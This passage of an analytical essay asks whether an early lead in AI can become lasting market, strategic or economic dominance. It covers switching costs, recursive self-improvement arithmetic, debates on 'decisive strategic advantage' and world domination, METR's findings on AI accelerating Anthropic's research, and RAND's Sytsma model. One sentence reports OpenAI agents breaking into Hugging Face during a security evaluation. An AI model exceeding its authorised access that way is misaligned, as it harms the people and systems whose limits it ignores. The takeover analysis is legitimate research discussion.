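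The companies also serve different customers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in October 2024 that consumers provided about three-quarters of its revenue. The research firm Sacra estimated in 2025 that businesses and software developers provided 70 to 75 percent of Anthropic's revenue. An early lead among consumers may therefore be weak evidence of who will win the business market.

### Does distribution beat an early start?

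Google can promote Gemini through Android, Gmail and its search engine. In Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*, Sensor Tower's Seema Shah says that about 81 percent of Gemini's users are on Android, compared with 70 percent of ChatGPT's. Gemini has about 662 million users, including about 126 million on other devices. If its Android share were 70 percent, like ChatGPT's, those 126 million would imply a total of about 420 million users. By this crude estimate, Gemini's advantage on Android accounts for at most a third or so of its users.

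Gemini also did well where Google had no such advantage. Its monthly users on Apple devices rose more than 800 percent in a year, and in early 2026 it was the second most downloaded AI assistant on those devices, after ChatGPT. Claude's users quadrupled in five months, though Anthropic owns no phone operating system or popular browser. Microsoft can put its Copilot assistant in front of every Windows user, yet Copilot had 1.6 percent of the market in May 2026. Meta's assistant had 2.5 percent, although that count may miss people who use it inside WhatsApp or Instagram.

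Meta has had more success with Muse, a personal agent it launched in 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. Meta's enormous audience probably helped, since its models had trailed the leaders. But opening an account takes little effort, and many of those people may have stopped using Muse. Meta also wasn't late, because OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, at about the same time and until December offered them only to customers on its more expensive plans. Muse therefore shows that a company with a large audience can find users for an agent quickly, but not that it could take them from a rival that had started years earlier.

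### How readily customers switch

On OpenRouter, customers switch models quickly. The ten most popular models in December 2025 processed about 60 percent of all text. The same ten processed about 30 percent in September, and none of them existed in February. Among companies, Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent early in the year before Google overtook it. In late August, xAI won customers from both with a cheap model for programming.

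Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, found that customers adopt a new model quickly and that its use levels off within weeks. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series mostly took business from older Sonnet models rather than from competitors, which suggests that many customers preferred to stay with Anthropic.

OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to switch than most. Many are young software companies, and they chose a service designed to make switching easy. Demirer and colleagues therefore also studied customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, who probably include more established businesses. The share that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. Yet most of those businesses gave over 90 percent of their work to a single model, so they seem to have been testing the others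 rather than dividing the work. Because almost all the popular models on Azure then came from OpenAI, even a business that used several may have had only one supplier. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to AI models.

Most customers don't switch for a lower price alone, either. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025. Customers may see differences that benchmarks don't measure, or they may be paying for a familiar brand, better support or more confidence about privacy.

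Kantrowitz reports that 20 percent of consumers who used chatbots had at least two of the apps by the end of 2025, up from 5 percent two years earlier. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many people kept using Bing once they had tried it, but few tried it without being paid. Rival chatbots seem to have less trouble getting people to try them, which makes it easier for users to see what they can do.

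### Agents, memory and export tools

A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe can ask a different one tomorrow and lose nothing. It is harder to leave an agent that has arranged someone's travel for a year. The agent may have access to their email, calendar and bank card, and they may have corrected it dozens of times about seats, budgets and family visits. A new agent would need the same permissions and would probably repeat some of the old mistakes.

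Export tools remove some of the difficulty of switching assistants. People can download their past ChatGPT conversations, and another assistant could extract the useful facts from the file. Common technical standards also help. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A business that has connected its customer database through such a standard doesn't have to rebuild the connection for each new supplier.

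But users can't transfer their trust in an agent by exporting old conversations. Someone who has watched an agent pay bills correctly for a year has good evidence that it is reliable, but no such evidence about a replacement, and a mistake with a bank account does more harm than a bad search result. Businesses face a similar problem when they have to check an agent's security before giving it access to their systems. The OECD expects these concerns to raise switching costs and to favor large companies that can sell AI and security products together.

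An agent's memory of one person, like a smart thermostat's record of one household, does little to win new customers. Nearly half of US consumers now use AI, but only a quarter use it every day, so most people haven't yet taught an agent much about themselves. An early leader in agents, which may not be OpenAI, could lock in many customers over the next few years.

In search, Google has the data, the defaults, the users' habits and the profits. In AI, different companies hold different advantages: OpenAI has the most users, Google has Android and its search profits, and Nvidia has the chips.

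| Feature | In search | In AI services | Protection for an AI leader, compared with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from user data | Clicks come only from having users | Developers can also buy, collect or generate data | Weaker |
| Fixed costs | Billions of dollars, spread over very cheap queries | Higher and rising, but each answer also costs money, and open-weight models are free to download | Stronger for the best models, weaker for the rest |
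| Distribution and defaults | Contracts secured half of US queries for Google | Android helps Gemini, but ChatGPT and Claude grew without a phone system | Weaker so far, and more useful to Google than to OpenAI |
| Switching costs | Little effort, but strong habits and inattention | Low for simple questions, higher for agents with memory and access to accounts | Similar now, possibly stronger later |
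| Control of inputs | Rivals can buy computers but not Google's click data | A few companies supply most chips and cloud computing | Stronger, but it protects the suppliers more than the leading developer |
| Use of several suppliers | Easy, but most people keep to one engine | More common among consumers than it was, while most businesses rely mainly on one model | Somewhat weaker |

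## Could AI that improves AI make a small lead permanent?

A better AI model might build the next one, a process AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. Search engines don't build their successors, which is a major reason to doubt that search is a good precedent for AI. If AI becomes good enough at research, the company with the best model will also have the best researchers, and its lead could grow.

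When progress is faster, a lag of a given number of months means a larger gap in capability, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how much larger. It is harder to say whether a follower would still be the same number of months behind after progress sped up, and much of the disagreement depends on that question.

### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose a follower is L months behind the leader, and capability doubles every d months for both. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). For a lag of four months, roughly that of the best open-weight models in early 2026, the formula gives these values:

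| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.16 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

The 3.6-month row is close to the present pace of growth in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it can complete half the time. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. At that pace, a follower four months behind can complete tasks a little under half as long as the leader's.

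That doesn't make the leader twice as powerful or useful. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. The human times come from contractors who are new to the problem, and someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

Steady exponential growth, however fast, also doesn't widen the ratio between the leader and a follower. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months and the lag stays at four months, the leader will still be ahead by a factor of 2.16 in ten years.

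### When the gap widens

One equation covers the main possibilities:

dC/dt = g × C^(1 + p)

C is an actor's capability, dC/dt is the speed at which it rises, and g is a constant. Capability grows at a rate of g × C^p relative to its current level. If p is zero, all actors grow at the same rate, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. If p is negative, the leader grows more slowly than the follower, and the ratio shrinks toward 1. If p is positive, the leader grows faster, and the ratio rises without limit for as long as the equation holds.

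With p = 1 and g = 1/24 a month, the follower starts at a capability of 1 and reaches 24/(24 − t) after t months. The leader, who is four months further along the same path, has by then reached 24/(20 − t).

| Months from the start | Follower | Leader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 19 | 4.8 | 24 | 5 |

The follower reaches every level of capability exactly four months after the leader, but the capability gap between them widens as growth speeds up. The equation gives the leader infinite capability at 20 months, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the growth before then.

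All this assumes that each company's growth depends only on its own capability. Suppose instead that the tools that speed up research reach everyone, perhaps because the leader sells them, and both companies' doubling time falls from 12 months to one. Both companies still grow at the same rate, so the leader stays 1.26 times ahead. That is a third of a doubling, which the follower now covers in ten days instead of four months. The leader would be 16 times ahead only if it stayed four months ahead while progress became twelve times faster.

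### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A company or government could have such a lead but be too cautious or too decent to use it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whether one project ends up far more powerful than its rivals depends largely on how long the move from human-level AI to superintelligence takes compared with the gap between projects. If the move takes two weeks, a rival four months behind won't have started it when the leader finishes. If it takes ten years, the same rival will be only four months behind for most of that time, and several projects could end up with similar power.

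The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one project could pull so far ahead. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's book, he argued that progress usually comes from many small improvements made in many different places. To outgrow the world, a project would need to improve itself faster than everyone else could improve everything else. Hanson saw no reason to expect a single insight to make that possible.

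The record so far partly supports each view. Ideas have spread between AI laboratories within months, as Hanson's view would suggest, but only three companies have held first place on Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 came out. Hanson's argument also has a gap, because a project can use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. It therefore doesn't have to out-invent the rest of the world to stay ahead.

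### A decisive lead from gradual progress

Kokotajlo (2019) built on that gap in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. For the sake of argument, he accepted AI researcher Paul Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead would shrink to between three years and about four months, and technology companies sometimes get that far ahead.

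He also thought the leader could keep such a lead, since leaks and spying wouldn't become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did, and investors would still wait years for a profit. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that some AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress were gradual.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 10 ideas a month, it is ten months behind. If public research then speeds up and gives every company 100 new ideas a month, the same 100-idea gap puts the rival only one month behind.

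If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the lag in time would stay the same, as it does in the equation. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the lag shrinks greatly as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead while progress sped up this way would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

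Kokotajlo kept part of the claim. He still guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when the acceleration began would probably gain a decisive advantage. When a commenter asked whether power over others might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, he allowed that it might. A shrinking time lag would then be less reassuring, but he had no historical data to settle the question.

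### Harder problems and limited computers

The sign of p depends partly on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether AI that had completely taken over AI research could keep improving its software faster and faster without more chips, and judged it plausible.

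Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes six months, and each doubling lets the AI do twice as much research per month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 7.5 months and the third about 9.4, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last.

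Computing power complicates this, because AI researchers need to run experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight in a calculation of research output. Eight times as many researchers sharing the same computers would then get only twice as much done. This weighting would cut the returns to extra research effort to about a third, below the level at which progress speeds itself up. In the favorable case above, doubling the AI's research effort would raise output only 1.26 times, and the next doubling would take about seven months instead of 4.5.

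One reply is that better software lets the same computers run more experiments, and a very good researcher may need fewer of them. It's also unclear whether the two-thirds weight would hold for a million AI researchers, since nobody has employed that many. One proposed experiment would randomly assign computing budgets to research teams, which would replace some of the guesswork with evidence.

A shortage of computing power doesn't necessarily help followers, though. If progress is limited by how many experiments a company can run, the company with the most chips can run the most experiments.

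### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR investigated this question at Anthropic, where its staff examined internal data and interviewed researchers for 11 weeks, from August to late October 2026. According to the findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's version of the Epoch index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

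METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. AI mostly assisted people instead of working alone. Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considered those estimates very weak evidence. If they were anywhere near right, most of the individual gain would not be speeding up the company as a whole.

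The main finding also calls for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR thought progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the frontier, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule that out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many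 of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up of its AI research, according to its October report on Gemini 4 Argon. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), gives the details. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind put down to more investment and computing power. AI wrote more than three-quarters of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed human input.

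Six weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in Gemini's recent gains. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he didn't explain how Google used it, and he also credited investments from six or seven months earlier. Both accounts could be true if AI's help kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed, or if Kavukcuoglu had newer models in mind. But Google needs to justify its AI spending to investors, and he apparently gave no measurements in the interview, whereas the October report includes them.

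Tests on actual research work suggest that AI can reliably complete only short tasks. Naam calculates that AI reaches an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. METR's 27-hour figure isn't directly comparable because it is for a 50 percent success rate, but Naam estimates that benchmark-based forecasts at the same success rate are more than 30 times too high. Still, AI can save a laboratory a lot of time by completing thousands of 16-minute tasks.

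In a METR test from July, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had been improving for two years. People had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent gain. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the best two AI models gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The companies behind those two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, have since released much stronger ones.

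Even a large speed-up widens a lead only if the leader gets more of it than its rivals. Google's index rose about 1.3 times as fast as before, and Anthropic's 1.9 times. If both had been progressing equally fast until then, and if both figures were exact, Anthropic would gain about seven months of progress at the old rate on Google every year. Among public models, Google instead largely caught up with Anthropic that fall. But Anthropic's acceleration is clearest in models it hasn't released, so a gap could be opening that the public indexes don't capture.

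### Can a leader keep its discoveries?

Secrecy determines whether a leader's progress depends on its own capability or on everyone's. Stolen plans have not always closed a gap quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. A trained AI model is a file, so it is easier to use than a set of plans. A thief with enough computers could run it the same day and use it to help develop the next model.

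A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects theft to become harder once AIs do the research, because no human employee will have secrets to leak and no human spy will be able to join the team. The commenter also thinks it won't be hard to stop the AIs from leaking. That second claim is hard to accept because in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An AI that ignores its limits could give away a secret as easily as an employee.

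Rivals can also imitate what they see. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson gives the example of OpenAI's o1 announcement, where a single graph made similar models much easier to build by showing that the model did better the more computing power it used on each answer. Selling access to a model helps rivals even more, because it allows distillation.

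Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" and rely on investors' money or government support. That looks harder now that they need billions of dollars every quarter, much of it from customers. A company can compromise by keeping its newest model to itself for a few months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this only delays imitation.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson also asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. He uses the equation above with p = 1 and replaces capability with economic output. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more labor and grow faster as it got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much.

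The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so size alone wouldn't be enough. If the other three-quarters traded freely among themselves, their larger economy would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share alone to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying the ratio of US output to everyone else's by eight gives roughly that number.

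Davidson finds the objection from imitation the most convincing. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An AI might guide workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To stop this, a government would have to block a lot of profitable trade, and its own companies would resist. He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any country would.

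A single company would have an even harder task. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company's machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. In the essay, he expected doubling to take about a year, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion worth after the same nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might have improved a great deal before the machines started building copies.

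None of these leads would be permanent on its own. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader approached them, its growth would slow while others caught up. Davidson thinks a leader could stay ahead by using its temporary advantage to take something that followers couldn't get later. His main example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. A country with 90 percent of the world economy might claim 90 percent of that energy or more, and would still have it after everyone else learned to build the same machines.

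## When would an early AI lead grow into economic dominance?

A leader might also pull ahead through ordinary investment. If a country earned more because it used AI, it could spend the extra income on chips and data centers, use still more AI and earn more again. This wouldn't require AI to improve itself. Sytsma built a mathematical model to find out when such a loop would be strong enough to overcome imitation, in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which RAND, an American research organization, published in February 2026.

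A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to catch up in time to matter. The term adapts Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" but describes income, not the power to dominate the world. A country could have such an advantage without wanting to force others to do anything. The advantage also needn't be permanent, because a large enough shock could end it.

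### Four gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and each could be a single country or an alliance. Both use artificial general intelligence, which means AI that can do any work a person can do. The model tracks four gaps between them:

- Δx, the technology gap, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each unit of labor.
- Δz, the deployment gap, is how much more labor the leader has per person because it uses more AI.
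- Δh, the hardware gap, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.
- Δκ, the capital gap, is how much more the leader has of everything else, such as factories and roads.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

A bloc's labor per person is 1 + ηa, where a is the number of AI agents per worker and η is how productive each agent is compared with a person. With two agents per worker, each as productive as a person, a bloc has three times the labor it would have without AI.

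The income gap is Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz), where 0.3 is roughly capital's share of income in rich countries. If the leader's technology is twice as good and it has three times as much labor per person, its income is 6^0.7, or about 3.5, times the follower's before it adds any capital. Once its capital has grown in line with its productivity, its income is six times the follower's. This adjustment is immediate in the fast-capital version of the model. In the slow version, half of it takes about ten years if capital wears out at 10 percent a year.

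### How one gap widens another

Three equations give the speed at which the first three gaps change:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The first equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, because a bloc learns nothing from AI it wants to use but lacks the chips to run. The last term of the second equation slows deployment when hardware is scarce and is zero otherwise.

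| Coefficient | What it does | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Give the leader a head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Shrinks the technology gap if negative, as the follower catches up, or widens it if positive, as better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Shrinks the deployment gap as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
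| λh | Shrinks the hardware gap as the follower builds capacity | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Turns experience from using AI into better technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Turns better technology into wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Turns higher income into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Sets how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If λx is −0.14 and nothing else is happening, half of the technology gap disappears in about five years.

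Sytsma based some of these ranges on past experience. The range for λz comes partly from smartphones, which took four years to spread from 10 to 50 percent of people, and the range for λh from how long chip factories and data centers take to build. The lowest μ corresponds to spending a few tenths of a percent of national income on AI infrastructure each year, about the current level worldwide, and the highest to spending 10 percent, as in a wartime effort. But β and ρ have no such basis, and Sytsma drew them from 0 to 1 to cover everything from no effect to a dominant one.

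In Sytsma's model, λx combines how much AI helps research with the opposing effect of how fast the results spread. A negative value therefore doesn't rule out AI that improves AI, since a λx of −0.1 could mean either that AI does nothing for research or that it helps enormously but the results spread even faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a follower that starts six months behind, instead treats the follower's own research and the diffusion of ideas from the leader as separate processes.

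### When a lead starts to grow

Once the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and only the feedback matters. Suppose λx is negative, so the technology gap would close if nothing else widened it.

With ample hardware, imagine that the technology gap stays at 1 for a while. It widens the deployment gap by ρ a year, until catch-up cancels the increase and the deployment gap settles at ρ/(−λz). A deployment gap of that size adds βρ/(−λz) a year to the technology gap, while catch-up removes −λx. The addition is larger, and the lead grows, if

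βρ > λx × λz.

With scarce hardware, the leader can use only as much AI as its chips can run, so hardware takes the place of deployment. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is Δx + Δh. A technology gap of 1 then widens the hardware gap until it settles at μ/(−(λh + μ)), which adds β times that amount to the technology gap each year. The lead grows if

βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

In both cases, the left side measures how strongly each gap widens the other, and the right side measures how quickly both would close without that effect. Slow capital delays the growth in income, but it doesn't change either comparison and can't stop a technology gap that is already widening.

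Sytsma illustrates the model with sets of coefficients that stand for different views of AI. Three of them have a negative λx:

| Set | Ample hardware: βρ against λx × λz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx × (λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | The gap closes in both cases |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | The gap grows in both cases |
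| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | The gap grows with ample hardware and closes with scarce hardware |

In the scaling-wall set, the leader learns little from AI use and the follower catches up quickly. In the flywheel set, the follower catches up almost as quickly, with λx, λz and λh all at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9.

The stable-gap set shows how a chip shortage can help the follower. If all three gaps start equal, the deployment gap widens while the hardware gap shrinks, so the leader immediately has too few chips for the AI it wants to use. The scarce-hardware comparison then applies, and the lead fades slowly, with a half-life of about 32 years. After two decades, the leader would still be well ahead but would not have a decisive economic advantage.

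Scarce hardware also slows the flywheel but doesn't stop it. With ample hardware, the gap would eventually double about once a year, compared with every four and a half years if hardware is scarce. Because the gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, one doubling turns a twofold lead into a fourfold lead, and a second makes it 16-fold.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of the coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The runs covered four lengths of head start and both speeds of capital adjustment, and each lasted 20 simulated years. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

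| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap closes in 20 to 24 percent of runs, however long the head start lasts. A longer head start mostly makes the growing gaps bigger by year 20. This follows from the thresholds, which don't contain φ, ξ or ψ. In the model, the first mover takes the lead, but whether it keeps that lead depends on the other coefficients.

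For a 100-fold income gap to open between blocs that start out equal, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. By contrast, the leader ended the runs in the middle column only about 30 percent richer on average. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap was still growing, though few people would call a 30 percent lead after two decades dominance.

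Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λx. In 80 of the other 82, the main cause was the loop from income to hardware and back. Only two runs reached the gap through the loop between deployment and learning alone, because a leader that rapidly expands its use of AI usually runs short of chips. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

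Sytsma applies the hardware loop to DeepSeek's inexpensive R1 model, arguing that a more efficient model can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment or hardware. By the same reasoning, China might gain an economic advantage without having the best models, because it is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale. American export controls aimed only at the best models wouldn't prevent this.

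### Could a follower stop it?

Sytsma then took the runs that reached 100-fold and let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. One response, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research. The other, ecosystem containment, uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

| Response | Strength | Avoided a 100-fold gap, self-reinforcing technology | Avoided a 100-fold gap, other runs |
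|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it.

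The thresholds help explain why denial works much better when technology doesn't reinforce itself. Denial weakens several parts of the hardware loop at once. In the flywheel set with scarce hardware, βμ starts at 0.09, far above the 0.02 on the other side of the comparison. Strong denial brings these numbers to 0.044 and 0.042, so the gap almost stops growing. Containment mainly changes ρ and λz, which don't appear in the scarce-hardware comparison.

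The responses did poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because of how Sytsma defined them. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the positive values of λx in the simulations average about 0.25. A policy that did more to slow the leader's research, or to spread its discoveries, would look more effective. The results for the other runs come from only about 80 cases.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial avoided a 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time if it began early but only 11.5 percent of the time if it began at the fivefold gap. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well at any of the early starting points and, at the fivefold gap, was three times as effective as weak denial.

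It is also hard to see how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. The Dutch restrictions on selling EUV machines hold back China, which is itself a follower in advanced chipmaking. A poorer bloc could restrict a richer one in a similar way only if the richer one depended on it, though such dependence may be common. Matan Chorev, who heads the RAND division that produced the model, expects the United States and China to have trouble turning AI leads into geopolitical dominance because they will still need other countries' resources and markets (Homeland Security News Wire, *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*).

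The follower would also have to recognize what kind of gap it faced. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving published a model in which developing countries adopt AI a fixed number of years late. In the model, their incomes end up at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay, even though no feedback holds them back. Faster growth alone widens the gap, as it does with a fixed lag between AI models. A follower in that position should adopt AI faster, and would gain little from trying to slow the leader down.

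Acting early on a mistaken diagnosis could be dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is a serious security risk for the United States. They want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A model in which a follower can choose only denial or containment leaves out this policy.

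### Why the shares aren't probabilities

The share of simulations that produce a 100-fold income gap, about half, depends on how often Sytsma drew each parameter value, so it should not be read as the probability that AI will produce such a gap. The most important parameter is λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 percent of runs, which made technology self-reinforcing from the start. None of those runs can converge. When λx is positive and λz is negative, their product is negative and therefore less than βρ, which is always at least zero. A similar argument applies when hardware is scarce.

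About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap. Only about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so did, and more than half of them converged. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of self-reinforcing technology, and accepts all the other ranges, should therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent. If they think the chance of self-reinforcing technology is 90 percent, that figure rises to about 70 percent. The simulations can't show which of these initial estimates is right.

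The upper limit of λx is also uncertain. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. Software has been doubling in effectiveness about every six months, which adds 1.4 to its natural logarithm each year, and automation might make progress four times as fast, an increase of three times the old rate. Sytsma assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's gain doesn't spread to the follower. These figures give a limit of 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If only a tenth of the gain stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2.

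Another problem is that this calculation gives the amount by which the gap would widen each year, whatever its size, but the model multiplies λx by the gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. At a gap of 4, a λx of 0.5 widens the gap by 2 a year, four times as much as the calculation supports.

The ranges for β and ρ also make growing gaps more likely. Their product averages 0.25, while λx × λz is at most 0.11 in runs without self-reinforcing technology. With β at 1, a leader with twice the follower's labor per person would double the ratio between their technologies every year just from the experience of using more AI. That is hard to reconcile with the diminishing returns companies usually get from user data, or with xAI's quick rise after starting without chatbot users.

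### Can a gap grow forever?

In the equations, a gap that passes the threshold grows without limit, because the follower closes the same fraction of it each year. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would approach "a very large, but finite, gap."

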